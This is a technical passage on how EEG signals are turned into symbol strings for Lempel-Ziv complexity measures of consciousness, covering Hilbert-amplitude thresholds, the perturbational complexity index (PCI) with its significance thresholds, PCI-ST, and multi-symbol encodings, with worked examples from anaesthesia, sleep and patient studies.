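Subtracting the mean is essential because a constant offset changes the signal but not its Hilbert transform. If x is the zero-mean signal and y is its Hilbert transform, leaving in an offset c makes the amplitude √((c + x)² + y²). If c is much larger than the oscillation, this is almost exactly c + x, and the program in effect thresholds the voltage at its mean.

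A mismatch between the first and last samples of a segment also distorts the amplitude near both ends, because the Fourier transform treats the segment as if it repeated forever. *Neural complexity EEG biomarkers of rapid and post-rapid ketamine effects*, a trial in older people with depression, left out the first ten seconds of each recording to reduce edge effects.

With this scheme, a 1 means that the channel is strongly active compared with its own average, and a 0 means that it is weakly active. Whether the voltage is positive or negative no longer matters. Take a 10 Hz wave whose strength rises and falls once a second:

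x(t) = (1 + 0.5 cos 2πt) · cos 20πt

If a 10 Hz wave has amplitude 1 + 0.5 cos 2πt, a median threshold on its voltage gives a string that changes 20 times a second and contains no trace of the modulation. A threshold on its Hilbert amplitude, set at the mean, gives alternating half-seconds of ones and zeros. This string reflects only the modulation, so a 20 Hz wave with the same modulation would give the same string.

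Thresholding also discards the depth of the modulation. Replacing 0.5 with 0.01 in the formula makes the wave almost steady, but the amplitude is still above its mean half the time, so the string is identical.

### Narrow and broad frequency bands

"Strongly active" is a fair description when the signal contains only a narrow band of frequencies. To see why, add two waves with sizes A and B and frequencies f and g. Their combined amplitude follows

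a² = A² + B² + 2AB cos(2π(f − g)t)

The amplitude therefore fluctuates at the difference between the two frequencies. If the waves are at 9 and 11 Hz, their sum looks like a 10 Hz rhythm that strengthens and weakens twice a second. With more components, each pair adds a term to the squared amplitude that fluctuates at the difference between their frequencies. In a signal limited to 8–13 Hz, no two components differ by more than 5 Hz, so the squared amplitude cannot contain anything faster than 5 Hz.

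The amplitude of broadband EEG is harder to interpret. In the previous section's example of a slow wave (1 Hz, amplitude 1) with a fast one (20 Hz, amplitude 0.2) on top, the formula's amplitude oscillates between 0.8 and 1.2 nineteen times a second. The string therefore changes 38 times a second, even though neither wave gets stronger or weaker. Its ones mark the moments when the fast component points in roughly the same direction as the slow one in the x-y plane, which has little to do with how active the channel is.

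An advantage of using the amplitude is that it responds to the fast wave throughout, whereas a median threshold on the voltage misses the fast wave about 87 per cent of the time. In a real recording, however, the slow waves also vary in size. When a large slow wave lifts the amplitude well above its mean, the fast wave again has no effect on the symbols. The string from a broadband recording thus mixes real changes in strength with interference between rhythms, and the two are difficult to separate afterwards.

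### The fraction of ones in a Gaussian signal

For a stationary Gaussian signal with mean zero and variance σ², the fraction of ones has an exact value. At any single moment, x and y are independent Gaussian variables, each with variance σ². The chance that the point (x, y) lies farther than r from the origin is

P(a > r) = exp(−r² / 2σ²)

This is the Rayleigh distribution. Its mean is σ√(π/2), or about 1.25σ. Setting r to this value gives

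p = exp(−π/4) ≈ 0.456

and H(p) is 0.994 bits. The median of the distribution is σ√(2 ln 2), or about 1.18σ, and a threshold there gives p = 0.5. The mean is only 6 per cent higher than the median and lowers the maximum entropy rate by less than 0.01 bits, so on Gaussian data the two thresholds nearly agree.

These values also hold for broadband Gaussian signals, because the distribution of the amplitude at any one moment does not depend on the spectrum. The bandwidth affects how quickly the symbols change.

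Brain signals are often burstier than this. Deep anaesthesia can make the EEG alternate between near-silence and short bursts. If the bursts are ten times as strong as the rest and take up a tenth of the time, a threshold at the mean amplitude marks only the bursts, so p falls to about 0.1. A median threshold keeps p at one half, but most of its ones mark noise, as in the earlier example of a signal with rare jumps.

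The threshold can be either the median or the mean of the Hilbert amplitude. Aamodt and colleagues used the median in eight-second windows of sleep EEG, and *Does Cognitive Load Affect Measures of Consciousness?* (Nilsen, Storm and Juel, 2024) used it in five-second windows of waking EEG. Schartner and colleagues used the mean.

### Amplitude or voltage against the mean amplitude

Descriptions of this method often leave out which series the program compares with the threshold. "We binarized the signal using the mean of its Hilbert amplitude" can mean that the program compares the amplitude with its own mean, or that it compares the voltage with the mean amplitude. These two comparisons give very different strings.

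In the Gaussian case, the voltage must exceed 1.25σ to become a 1. Only 10.5 per cent of samples do, and H(p) falls from 0.994 to 0.485. The ones now mark the tops of large positive waves, while equally large negative waves become zeros. Reversing the polarity of the electrode therefore changes the string, although it does not change the amplitude.

*High-Density EEG in a Charles Bonnet Syndrome Patient* (Piarulli, Annen and colleagues, 2021) gives an explicit example of the voltage version. People with Charles Bonnet syndrome have lost some or all of their sight and see vivid hallucinations that they usually know to be unreal. The patient, an 85-year-old blind man, began to hallucinate during the recording. Piarulli and colleagues filtered his EEG into delta (1–4 Hz), theta (4–8 Hz) and alpha (8–13 Hz) bands, and calculated the mean Hilbert amplitude for each channel and 15-second segment.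 According to their formula, a sample becomes a 1 if the filtered voltage is at or above that mean.

Complexity in the alpha band was significantly higher during the hallucinations than at rest over large parts of the scalp, but did not differ significantly in the other two bands. If the filtered signals were roughly Gaussian, about nine tenths of the symbols were zeros. With so few ones, the Lempel-Ziv count is sensitive to small changes in their proportion, p. Stronger bursts of alpha could change how often the voltage reaches the threshold, so part of the difference in complexity might come from the number of large peaks. The data also come from a single patient, with 30 segments of rest and 32 of hallucination.

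Other papers are less explicit about whether they compare the voltage or the Hilbert amplitude with the threshold. In *Assessing the state of consciousness for individual patients using complex, statistical stimuli* (2020), Górska, Rupp and colleagues played changing sounds to healthy volunteers and to 24 patients with disorders of consciousness. They write that they binarized the data around "the average amplitude of the signal's Hilbert-transform". Read literally, this means they compared the voltage with the threshold, but they also say they followed an earlier implementation, which may have used the amplitude. Their scores were higher in awake volunteers and minimally conscious patients than in sleepers and unresponsive patients. They divided the Lempel-Ziv count by the entropy of the symbols, which would partly compensate for a low p under either reading.

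The threshold in the ketamine trial is also ambiguous. The data were "Hilbert transformed and binarized" against the mean of the "rectified signal". This normally means the absolute value of the voltage, which has a mean of only 0.80σ for a Gaussian signal, but it could also mean the absolute value of the analytic signal, which is the Hilbert amplitude.

| Compared with the threshold | Threshold | Value for a Gaussian signal | p | H(p) |
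|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amplitude | Median amplitude | 1.18σ | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| Amplitude | Mean amplitude | 1.25σ | 0.456 | 0.994 |
| Voltage | Mean amplitude | 1.25σ | 0.105 | 0.485 |
| Voltage | Mean absolute voltage | 0.80σ | 0.212 | 0.746 |

Sometimes only a figure or its caption makes clear what was binarized. The text of *Informativeness of Auditory Stimuli Does Not Affect EEG Signal Diversity* says the mean envelope was used to binarize "the signal", but the caption of the first figure makes clear that the envelope itself was binarized. Schartner and colleagues' description of the threshold is also incomplete without their diagram, which shows the amplitude being converted to zeros and ones. *Recovery of consciousness and cognition after general anesthesia in humans* states that each channel's instantaneous amplitude was binarized at its own mean, and mentions a supplementary check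 of other thresholds.

Reporting p would usually show whether the researchers used the amplitude or the voltage. A value near 0.46 suggests the amplitude, while a value near 0.1 suggests the voltage. Very bursty data could make the two cases harder to tell apart, so publishing the code is safer.

### A pure sine

A pure sine shows how both methods can fail. Its Hilbert amplitude is constant, so every sample equals the mean. The string is therefore all ones if the rule is "at or above" the mean and all zeros if it is "strictly above". LZ76 divides either string into only two words, which is sensible for such a regular signal. But shuffling a constant string doesn't change it, so dividing by the shuffled string's word count gives a score of 1, the value expected for random data.

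On a computer, rounding errors make the calculated amplitude differ from its mean in the last few digits, and the threshold turns these errors into a string that may look random. If the segment doesn't contain a whole number of cycles, distortions at its ends also affect the symbols.

Comparing the voltage of a sine wave with its mean Hilbert amplitude gives almost all zeros, because the voltage reaches the amplitude only at the peak of each cycle. At most, an occasional 1 appears where a sample falls exactly on a peak. A median threshold on the voltage works better for this signal because it gives a regular alternation of ones and zeros, with a low Lempel-Ziv count.

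The EEG signal closest to a perfect sine is a strong, steady rhythm after narrow filtering. Small fluctuations in its amplitude, or a little noise, can determine the entire string. Researchers can detect this by checking the ratio of the amplitude's standard deviation to its mean. The ratio is about 0.5 for a Gaussian signal, so a much lower value is a warning sign.

### The propofol study

Much of the amplitude threshold's use in consciousness research stems from Schartner and colleagues' study of propofol. The researchers recorded seven volunteers with 256 electrodes at 1,000 samples per second, for 20 minutes in each of four states: wakeful rest, mild sedation with slower responses to commands, loss of consciousness with no response to commands, and wakeful rest after recovery. Propofol in arterial blood averaged 1.91 micrograms per millilitre during mild sedation and 3.87 during loss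 of consciousness.

They removed segments and channels with obvious artefacts, filtered out mains interference at 50 and 100 Hz, and reduced the sampling rate to 250 Hz. They then applied a surface Laplacian, which subtracts a weighted sum of the neighbouring electrodes' signals from each electrode. Electrical fields spread along the skull, so nearby electrodes partly record the same activity. The Laplacian reduces this overlap, which would otherwise make the combined string more repetitive.

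A clustering algorithm selected 25 electrodes spread evenly over the scalp. Cleaning left 9 to 14 minutes of data per volunteer in each state, or about 60 ten-second segments. Schartner and colleagues thresholded each channel's amplitude at its mean for the segment, combined the 25 channels into one string, and divided the string's LZW score by the score of the same symbols in random order.

To compare states within each volunteer, they used Cohen's d, the difference between the two means divided by the pooled standard deviation of the segments. They counted a difference as substantial if d exceeded 0.8. The table shows how many volunteers were in each category for Lempel-Ziv complexity.

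| State A | State B | Substantially higher in A | No substantial difference | Substantially higher in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rest before propofol | Mild sedation | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Rest before propofol | Loss of consciousness | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Rest before propofol | Rest after recovery | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| Rest after recovery | Mild sedation | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Rest after recovery | Loss of consciousness | 6 | 1 | 0 |
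| Mild sedation | Loss of consciousness | 3 | 4 | 0 |

Complexity was clearly lower during loss of consciousness than during either period of wakeful rest, and it recovered afterwards. A single complexity cut-off separated initial rest from loss of consciousness in all seven volunteers. The results for mild sedation were less consistent.

Across the group, complexity was lower during loss of consciousness than in every other state (p < 0.01), and lower in mild sedation than in either period of rest (p < 0.05). These tests treated the states as separate groups of people, although the same seven volunteers were in every state. The usual paired test, a two-sided signed-rank test, cannot give a p-value below 0.016 with seven people. The consistent direction of the change is therefore more persuasive than the exact significance levels.

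The other Lempel-Ziv variants in their supplement gave nearly identical results. The contrast was also broadly the same with 5, 10, 50 or 100 channels, and with segments between 0.2 and 20 seconds long, except that one volunteer's difference was significant only in segments of at least two seconds. When they took 25 channels from a single lobe of the brain, six of the seven volunteers still showed a substantial drop in every lobe.

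A simpler explanation for the drop in complexity is that slow waves increased. The share of power in the delta band was substantially higher during loss of consciousness in six volunteers, and it separated rest from loss of consciousness about as well as complexity did. To test this explanation, Schartner and colleagues divided their complexity scores by those of surrogate signals with the same power spectrum but random phases. The pattern of results changed little, so the spectrum of each channel probably does not account for the whole drop. However, they randomized each channel independently, which also removes the relations between channels. The remaining drop could therefore come from channels becoming more alike rather than from each channel becoming more regular.

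Schartner and colleagues also repeated the analysis after filtering the signals, which makes the amplitude easier to interpret. Complexity was substantially higher at rest than during loss of consciousness in six volunteers in the gamma band (30–70 Hz) and in five each in the delta, alpha and beta (13–30 Hz) bands. In the theta band, it was substantially higher at rest in only one volunteer and substantially lower in two. They concluded from all their measures together that theta and alpha contributed less than the other bands, but for Lempel-Ziv complexity alone, alpha showed the difference in as many volunteers as delta and beta.

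The absolute scores were high, within 25 per cent of those for random data even during loss of consciousness. The perturbational complexity index (PCI), a Lempel-Ziv score of the brain's response to a magnetic pulse, is generally lower under propofol. Schartner and colleagues point out that PCI sorts the channels by their overall activity before compression, which makes the string more orderly. Their threshold makes every channel about equally active, so sorting would add little order. Schartner accepts in the abstract of his thesis, *On the relation between complex brain activity and consciousness* (2017), that these measures may be less sensitive and specific than PCI, but notes that they are quick to calculate and need only a resting recording.

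### Reasons for and against using the amplitude

The main argument for using the amplitude is that it fits the idea that consciousness involves a varied succession of active brain regions. Thresholding turns the data into a table with one row per channel and one column per time point, and each column shows which channels are active at that moment. Researchers call this set of channels a coalition. If that idea is right, it makes sense to ask how varied the coalitions are. Thresholding the voltage would instead show which channels are positive, which is harder to interpret because the sign of a scalp voltage depends partly on the reference electrode and the direction the active cells face.

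Schartner and colleagues also measured this variety directly with amplitude coalition entropy, which they calculated from how often each coalition occurs in the same table. It was substantially higher at rest than during loss of consciousness in six volunteers, the same number as for Lempel-Ziv complexity. But 25 channels can form more than 33 million coalitions, and a ten-second segment has only 2,500 time points. Nilsen and colleagues argue that such undersampling inflates both measures. They therefore used nine channels, with 512 possible coalitions and 3,000 time points per segment.

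In Nilsen and colleagues' 12 waking volunteers, average complexity was 0.92 during both a simple counting task and a demanding memory task. While counting, however, one volunteer scored below 0.88, a cut-off for consciousness taken from earlier work. The researchers suggest that differences in preprocessing, channel selection and the original basis for the cut-off may explain this. Using an amplitude threshold alone does not make scores from different laboratories comparable.

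Each channel has its own threshold, so "active" means active relative to that channel, and a weak channel gets about as many ones as a strong channel. As with the voltage thresholds, the overall size of the signal cannot affect the score, but here this also removes real differences in strength between regions.

A more serious objection is that the amplitude discards phase. If one channel is the exact negative of another, both have the same amplitude and produce identical strings, although one peaks whenever the other is at its lowest. Schartner and colleagues demonstrated the difference between amplitude and phase in a Kuramoto model, a simulation of coupled oscillators, with eight communities of 32 oscillators and one signal per community. As they varied the delay between communities, the variety of synchronized groups peaked at an intermediate level of synchrony, where the Lempel-Ziv complexity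 of the amplitudes dipped slightly. A researcher using only the amplitude would have missed this peak, or even taken it for a small loss of complexity.

The Hilbert transform also smooths the string. A median threshold on the voltage turns independent Gaussian samples into a string of fair coin tosses. But the transform computes each value of y from many samples of x, so neighbouring amplitudes are related even when the original samples are not. For independent Gaussian samples, the squared amplitudes of successive samples have a correlation of 4/π², or about 0.41. With a threshold at the mean amplitude, each symbol differs from the one before it with a probability of about 0.37, compared with 0.50 for coin tosses.

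Narrow filtering makes the smoothing much stronger. In the 8–13 Hz band, the fastest component of the squared amplitude takes at least 0.2 seconds to complete a cycle, or 50 samples at 250 samples per second. A single channel then gives long runs of identical symbols, and a ten-second segment contains relatively few changes from which to estimate complexity. Narrow bands, where the amplitude is easiest to interpret, therefore need the longest recordings.

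## Thresholds set by a statistical test against baseline

The thresholds described so far come from the same stretch of recording that they divide into ones and zeros, so a channel usually gets a sizeable share of ones whatever the brain is doing. A significance threshold comes from the activity just before a stimulus. Researchers stimulate the brain many times and write 1 only where the response is larger than expected by chance, given that earlier activity.

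*A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior* (Casali et al., 2013) introduced the best-known score of this kind, the perturbational complexity index (PCI). Casali and colleagues wanted a score that would be low both when the response stays near the stimulated spot because brain regions are not interacting, and when it spreads everywhere but every region does the same thing.

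### From magnetic pulse to binary matrix

The calculation has six steps:

1. A coil at the scalp delivers a brief magnetic pulse, which induces an electric field of 80 to 160 volts per metre at the surface of the cortex. Sixty electrodes record the EEG. A session has about 200 pulses, or about 250 in the sleep experiments.
2. A program lines up the trials on the pulse and averages them. Activity unrelated to the pulse mostly cancels out. The example that Casali and colleagues illustrate averages 150 trials.
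3. The program estimates which currents in the cortex produced the averaged voltages. Many patterns of current would fit 60 voltages equally well, so it picks the one with the smallest weighted size.
4. A statistical test on the pre-pulse recording sets a threshold for these currents.
5. Each cortical source gets a row in a matrix and each time point in the first 300 milliseconds gets a column. An entry is 1 if the current is significant and 0 otherwise.
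6. The program sorts the rows by their total activity and counts the Lempel-Ziv words in the matrix.

PCI is this word count divided by the count expected for a long random string with the same length and fraction of ones. The later section on normalization covers this correction.

The test in step 4 is a bootstrap, which estimates chance levels by resampling the data. A typical version draws random samples from the pre-pulse part of each trial, averages them across trials as if a pulse had occurred there, and repeats this many times. The results show how large an average can get without any pulse.

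With 1,000 sources and 725 samples per second, 300 milliseconds gives about 217,000 entries. If each had a 1 per cent chance of a false positive, an unstimulated brain would produce about 2,170 ones. The usual correction takes the largest value across all sources and times in each resampled average, and sets the threshold so that 1 per cent of these maxima exceed it. Only 1 per cent of unstimulated sessions would then contain any ones.

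*TMS-EEG and resting-state EEG applied to altered states of consciousness* follows the procedure of Casali and colleagues and gives the significance level as 0.01. It also puts false positives at 1 per cent of the values, which is consistent with testing each value separately at that level. A paper that reports only "p < 0.01" does not show whether the threshold was corrected for multiple comparisons, although the corrected threshold can be twice as high as the uncorrected one.

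A 1 in this test marks a place and moment at which the pulse had a detectable effect, unlike a 1 under a median threshold. Most entries can therefore be 0, and the fraction of ones can differ greatly between two people or two states. Casali and colleagues argue that the test makes PCI less sensitive to noise and muscle activity than scores from spontaneous recordings, because activity rarely reaches the threshold unless it consistently follows the pulse.

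### No response, and the same response everywhere

Suppose the pulse has no effect. A median threshold would still turn half of each channel into ones, and the word count would be high if the remaining noise were irregular. With the corrected significance threshold, the matrix is almost certainly all zeros, which LZ76 divides into two words. This low count fits the absence of an effect, but PCI is undefined because its formula divides by the entropy of the matrix, which is zero.

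The uncorrected threshold is riskier. Even if the brain does not respond at all, about 1 per cent of the entries are ones. If these are scattered at random, the matrix has few words, but about as many as any random matrix with so few ones, so its PCI is close to 1, which is higher than anyone scores when awake. In practice, the score would be lower, because neighbouring sources and successive samples resemble each other and false positives therefore tend to cluster. *TMS-EEG and resting-state EEG applied to altered states of consciousness* guards against this by checking that the entropy of every matrix exceeds 0.08, the binary entropy for 1 per cent of ones. Casali and colleagues likewise warn that PCI is reliable only if the pulse causes a significant response, so they avoided stimulating damaged cortex in patients.

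Suppose the pulse causes the same large response everywhere, so that every source is active for the first 150 milliseconds and silent for the next 150. Reading the matrix one time point at a time gives a long run of ones followed by a long run of zeros, which LZ76 parses into three words regardless of the number of sources. With 217,000 entries, PCI is about 0.0002. Half the entries are ones, as under a median threshold, but the low score correctly reflects that all the sources responded identically.

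Sleep can produce something similar. Casali and colleagues show one volunteer who received a pulse of 90 volts per metre while awake and again in non-REM sleep, then one of 160 volts per metre in sleep. During sleep, the weaker pulse caused a brief local response, while the stronger one activated many regions steadily for a few hundred milliseconds. PCI was 0.51 in wakefulness, and 0.21 and 0.23 in the two sleep sessions.

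### How noise and trial number move the threshold

The remaining test is a response that stays the same while the baseline noise doubles. If the noise in single trials has a standard deviation σ and the program averages n independent trials, the noise in the average has a standard deviation of σ/√n. The threshold is a multiple of this:

threshold = z · σ / √n

For Gaussian noise and a two-sided test, z is 2.6 at an uncorrected level of 1 per cent. Dividing that 1 per cent among 217,000 entries, treated as independent, raises z to about 5.5. The bootstrap would give a somewhat lower value because the entries are far from independent.

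Doubling the noise or using a quarter as many trials doubles the threshold. To see how this affects the string, we can treat the 16 invented samples from the first section (1, 2, 4, 6, 9, 3, 7, 4, 2, 8, 3, 1, 4, 6, 2, 9) as the size of the true average response at one source and set z to 5.5.

| Trials n | Baseline noise σ | Threshold | String | p | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 10 | 2.2 | 0011111101101101 | 11/16 | 4 |
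| 150 | 10 | 4.5 | 0001101001000101 | 6/16 | 6 |
| 38 | 10 | 8.9 | 0000100000000001 | 2/16 | 4 |
| 150 | 20 | 9.0 | 0000100000000001 | 2/16 | 4 |
| 600 | 20 | 4.5 | 0001101001000101 | 6/16 | 6 |

The brain's response is identical in every row, but the word count rises when the number of trials goes from 38 to 150 and falls when it goes from 150 to 600. With enough trials, the smallest real effect becomes significant, and a source that responds weakly throughout is coded as all ones. Dividing by the entropy does not fix this, since the divided scores in the first three rows are 1.12, 1.57 and 1.84 (they exceed 1 because the strings are short).

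Real matrices are much larger, and how much their scores change with the threshold depends on how many currents lie near it. The score would barely change for a response that rises far above the noise and then stops abruptly, but it would change more for one that fades gradually or reaches distant regions only weakly.

In 110 sessions with awake volunteers, using fields between 80 and 160 volts per metre, Casali and colleagues found no significant effect of intensity on PCI (P = 0.4). This is reassuring because a stronger pulse should usually lift the response further above the baseline, much as extra trials lower the threshold. *A comprehensive neural simulation of slow-wave sleep and highly responsive wakefulness dynamics* varied the stimulus over a wider range, from a tenth to ten times the strength of the background noise. PCI was typically higher in the model's wake-like settings than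 in its sleep-like ones. Neither study varied the number of trials or the significance level directly.

Recent work has often reused PCI values from earlier studies, as *Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms* (2025) and *Thermodynamics of consciousness* (2026) did when comparing PCI with other measures. Such comparisons cannot show whether a different threshold would have changed the values.

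The number of usable trials can differ between states, for example because awake people move more and lose more trials to artefacts. Using the same number of trials in each state removes this difference, but the large slow waves of sleep and anaesthesia still raise the threshold by increasing the baseline noise before the pulse.

### PCI in wakefulness, sleep and anaesthesia

Casali and colleagues analysed 208 sessions from 32 healthy volunteers and 20 patients with brain injuries. Patients in a vegetative state are awake but show only reflexes. Those in a minimally conscious state show some behaviour beyond reflexes, such as following an object with their eyes, and those with locked-in syndrome are conscious but almost completely paralysed.

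| Condition | People | PCI range | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wakefulness | 32 | 0.44–0.67 | 0.55 |
| Non-REM sleep | 6 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.24 |
| Midazolam | 6 | 0.23–0.31 | 0.28 |
| Xenon | 6 | 0.12–0.31 | 0.23 |
| Propofol, unconscious | 6 | 0.13–0.30 | 0.23 |
| Propofol, sedated | 6 | 0.34–0.42 | 0.39 |
| Vegetative state | 6 | 0.19–0.31 | 0.24 |
| Minimally conscious state | 6 | 0.32–0.49 | 0.39 |
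| Emerged from minimally conscious state | 6 | 0.37–0.52 | 0.43 |
| Locked-in syndrome | 2 | 0.51–0.62 | 0.57 |

Among the healthy volunteers, PCI values from the 42 sessions without consciousness did not overlap with those from the 110 waking sessions. One volunteer had a PCI of 0.46 in REM sleep and reported a dream on waking.

A higher threshold during sleep and anaesthesia is unlikely to explain the whole difference in PCI between waking and unconsciousness. In non-REM sleep, the strong pulse caused a clearly significant response in many regions, and PCI was still low. The baseline is more likely to matter for weak responses and for scores near the boundary. The gap between healthy waking and unconsciousness is 0.13, but the highest score in the vegetative state is only 0.01 below the lowest in the minimally conscious state.

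Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues (2016), in *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity*, calibrated a cutoff of 0.31 on a benchmark of 150 people who could report whether they had been conscious. Some had been unresponsive while dreaming or under ketamine but remembered vivid experiences afterwards. *Segregated brain state during hypnosis* describes values below the cutoff as a generally accepted sign of unconsciousness. The cutoff classified the whole benchmark correctly, according to Comolatti, Pigorini and colleagues (2019), in *A fast and general method to empirically estimate the complexity*. Patients are a harder test because the cutoff was not derived from them. It detected 94 per cent of those who were minimally conscious. Nine of 43 vegetative patients also scored above it, and these nine had a better chance of recovering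 consciousness.

*Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients* applied the cutoff to a new sample of 24 patients. Eleven of the 12 minimally conscious patients and 4 of the 11 unresponsive patients scored above it. Those four may have been conscious but unable to show it, or the index may have been wrong. It is not possible to tell which from behaviour alone.

Both patient studies allowed several stimulation sites and scored each patient by the highest PCI from any site. This is reasonable if a damaged site could hide a healthy response elsewhere. But PCI varies randomly, so the maximum tends to rise with more sites. If patients had different numbers of sites, their scores are not strictly comparable.

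Even healthy people can score only slightly above the PCI cutoff. In *Sleep-like cortical OFF-periods disrupt causality and complexity in the brain*, PCI ranged from 0.32 to 0.64 in awake volunteers and from 0.13 to 0.30 in unresponsive patients. Changing the statistical threshold could therefore reclassify some people if it moved PCI by even a few hundredths, though the difference between the groups could remain.

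### PCI-ST: counting state transitions

Comolatti and colleagues developed a variant called PCI-ST (ST stands for state transitions). They object that a single significance threshold can miss fast oscillations on top of large slow waves in scalp signals, the same objection raised earlier against the median. Estimating the sources first reduces this problem, but takes time and requires a detailed model of the head.

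PCI-ST works directly on the averaged electrode signals:

1. A principal component analysis combines the electrodes into a few uncorrelated signals, or components. The program keeps enough of them to cover at least 99 per cent of the strength of the response, then drops those with a low signal-to-noise ratio.
2. For each component, it calculates the difference in voltage between every pair of time points, separately for the baseline and the response.
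3. It chooses a distance ε and treats two time points as being in the same state if their voltages differ by less than ε.
4. It counts how often the signal changes state, and averages the count over all reference points.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 for many values of ε, and keeps the one at which the response has the largest excess of transitions over the baseline.

For example, suppose a component has the values 0, 1, 0, 1 before the pulse and 0, 4, 1, 5 after it. With ε = 2, the response alternates between being within 2 of its first value and being farther away, which makes three transitions. Measuring distance from any of the other three response values also gives three transitions. The baseline has none, because all its values are within 2 of each other. With ε = 6, neither the baseline nor the response has any transitions, so the pulse would appear to have no effect.

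For component i, the excess is

ΔNSTᵢ = T · [NST(response) − k · NST(baseline)]

where NST is the average number of transitions at the best ε, T is the number of samples in the response, and k controls how heavily baseline transitions count. PCI-ST is the sum of ΔNSTᵢ over the components. It is high when the response contains several distinct components, each with many more transitions than the baseline.

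| | PCI | PCI-ST |
|---|---|---|
| Signals | Estimated cortical currents | Principal components of the electrodes |
| Threshold | One significance level | The ε with the largest excess of transitions |
| Other main choices | Head model, source estimation, bootstrap | 99 per cent rule, minimum signal-to-noise ratio, k, range of ε |
| Counted | Lempel-Ziv words | State transitions |
| Upper limit | 1 for very long strings | None |

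PCI-ST removes the source model, the binary matrix, the Lempel-Ziv parsing and the division by entropy, but adds several numerical settings. Its values are on a different scale, so the cutoff of 0.31 does not apply. Searching for the best ε also favours the response, because even if the baseline and the response contained only noise, some value of ε would probably give the response more transitions by chance. The minimum signal-to-noise ratio and k both limit this effect.

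Comolatti and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between PCI-ST and PCI in 382 sessions from 108 healthy people. PCI-ST averaged 47.9 in wakefulness and 14.2 in non-REM sleep and anaesthesia, and separated these conditions as well as PCI did. It took 0.7 seconds to compute, while PCI took about 270. With 60 electrodes, PCI-ST detected 45 of 49 patients in a minimally conscious state, and with 19 it detected 44.

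### Rats under propofol

In *General Anesthesia Disrupts Complex Cortical Dynamics in Response to Intracranial Electrical Stimulation*, Arena, Comolatti and colleagues (2021) applied PCI-ST to rats. They stimulated the motor cortex through an implanted electrode with a 1-millisecond current pulse every ten seconds, and recorded from screws in the skull. For each state, they averaged the first 90 usable trials (80 in one case).

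They chose the minimum signal-to-noise ratio with a test for false complexity. For each recording, they made 16 artificial cases in which both the "baseline" and the "response" came from periods without a response, so the correct score was zero. They then raised the minimum ratio until the median score reached zero, at 1.8. This bases the setting on cases where the correct score is known, but up to half of them could still be false positives, with scores above zero.

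| Nine rats, 80–600 ms after the pulse | Awake | Propofol |
|---|---|---|
| PCI-ST | 42.35 | 6.63 |
| Principal components | 4.44 | 1.55 |
| State transitions per component | 9.42 | 4.14 |

The p-value for each difference was 0.004, the lowest the paired test can give with nine animals. Immediately after the pulse, complexity was similar in both states. It diverged after about 80 milliseconds, as activity kept changing in the awake rats but soon became simpler under propofol.

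Propofol also produced large slow waves before the pulse. These could make it harder for weak components to reach the minimum ratio, so the lower number of components may partly reflect the baseline. *Cortico-thalamo-cortical interactions modulate electrically evoked EEG responses in mice* states that PCI-ST is low if the response is very small relative to the signal before the stimulus. In that study, PCI-ST fell from 45.5 in wakefulness to 16.5 under isoflurane in 31 mice. Adding the anaesthetized baseline noise to the waking trials and recalculating the score would help test whether the baseline contributes to the drop.

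### Recordings without a stimulus

A spontaneous recording has no pulse, so it has no pre-pulse baseline and no event for aligning repeated trials. Without aligned trials, averaging cannot separate a consistent response from the background. An artificial network can receive a stimulus, but if it contains no noise, its baseline may have no variance (see the section on continuous activations).

Researchers could pick an arbitrary stretch of the recording as a baseline and test the rest against it. If the signal is stationary, an uncorrected test at the 1 per cent level would turn about 1 per cent of the samples into ones. These would be the largest voltages, and the entropy rate could be at most H(p), about 0.08 bits per symbol.

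Using wakefulness as the baseline for anaesthesia is worse, because larger slow waves could then look like greater complexity, whereas studies usually find that complexity falls under anaesthesia. Suppose the voltage is Gaussian and anaesthesia doubles its standard deviation without changing its pattern over time. A threshold of 2.6 waking standard deviations is only 1.3 standard deviations under anaesthesia, so the fraction of ones, p, rises from 0.01 to 0.20. The entropy H(p) rises from 0.08 to 0.72 bits, and the Lempel-Ziv word count would probably rise with it.

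Schartner and colleagues therefore replaced the significance threshold with the mean Hilbert amplitude for their resting EEG. This also changes how a widespread pattern of ones can be interpreted. In PCI, it is evidence that the effect of a local pulse has travelled through the brain, but in a resting recording it is not evidence that the regions interact.

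## Encodings with more than two symbols

An alphabet of more than two symbols can keep more detail from the signal than a binary one. LZ76 needs no changes to handle it, because the algorithm only checks whether two symbols are the same. A difference of one level between two samples therefore breaks a match just as a larger difference does.

Researchers use four main kinds of larger alphabet:

| Encoding | What one symbol records | Alphabet size k |
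|---|---|---|
| Amplitude bins | The range of values that contains the sample | Number of bins |
| Ordinal patterns | The rank order of d successive samples | d! (6 for d = 3) |
| Joint symbols | Which of m binary channels are 1 at that moment | 2^m |
| EEG microstates | The template that best matches the map of voltages across the scalp | Number of templates, often 4 |

### One series in two encodings

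The first eight samples of the invented series are 1, 2, 4, 6, 9, 3, 7, 4. Tertiles are thresholds that divide the samples into a low, a middle and a high third. Eight samples do not divide evenly into thirds, but thresholds at 3.5 and 5 come close, with three low samples (coded 0), two middle ones (coded 1) and three high ones (coded 2). The encoded string is 00122021.

For ordinal patterns of three samples, a window moves along the series one sample at a time, and each sample in the window gets its rank, with 1 for the smallest:

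| Samples in the window | Pattern |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4 | 123 |
| 2, 4, 6 | 123 |
| 4, 6, 9 | 123 |
| 6, 9, 3 | 231 |
| 9, 3, 7 | 312 |
| 3, 7, 4 | 132 |

LZ76 divides the tertile string into five words, 0 · 01 · 2 · 20 · 21. If A, B, C and D stand for the four patterns in order of appearance, the ordinal string is AAABCD, which LZ76 divides into four words, A · AAB · C · D. These counts can't be compared directly, because the strings differ in length and alphabet size (the section on normalization covers this).

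The tertile and ordinal strings change symbols at different points in the signal. The steady climb from 1 to 9 passes through all three tertiles but repeats a single ordinal pattern. The two samples of 4 have the same tertile symbol, although the first is part of a climb and the second follows a peak.

### Amplitude bins

Equal-width bins divide the range from the smallest to the largest sample into k equal parts. Equal-count bins use quantiles, so that each symbol covers about the same number of samples. Tertiles and quartiles are the usual examples, and the median threshold is the two-bin case.

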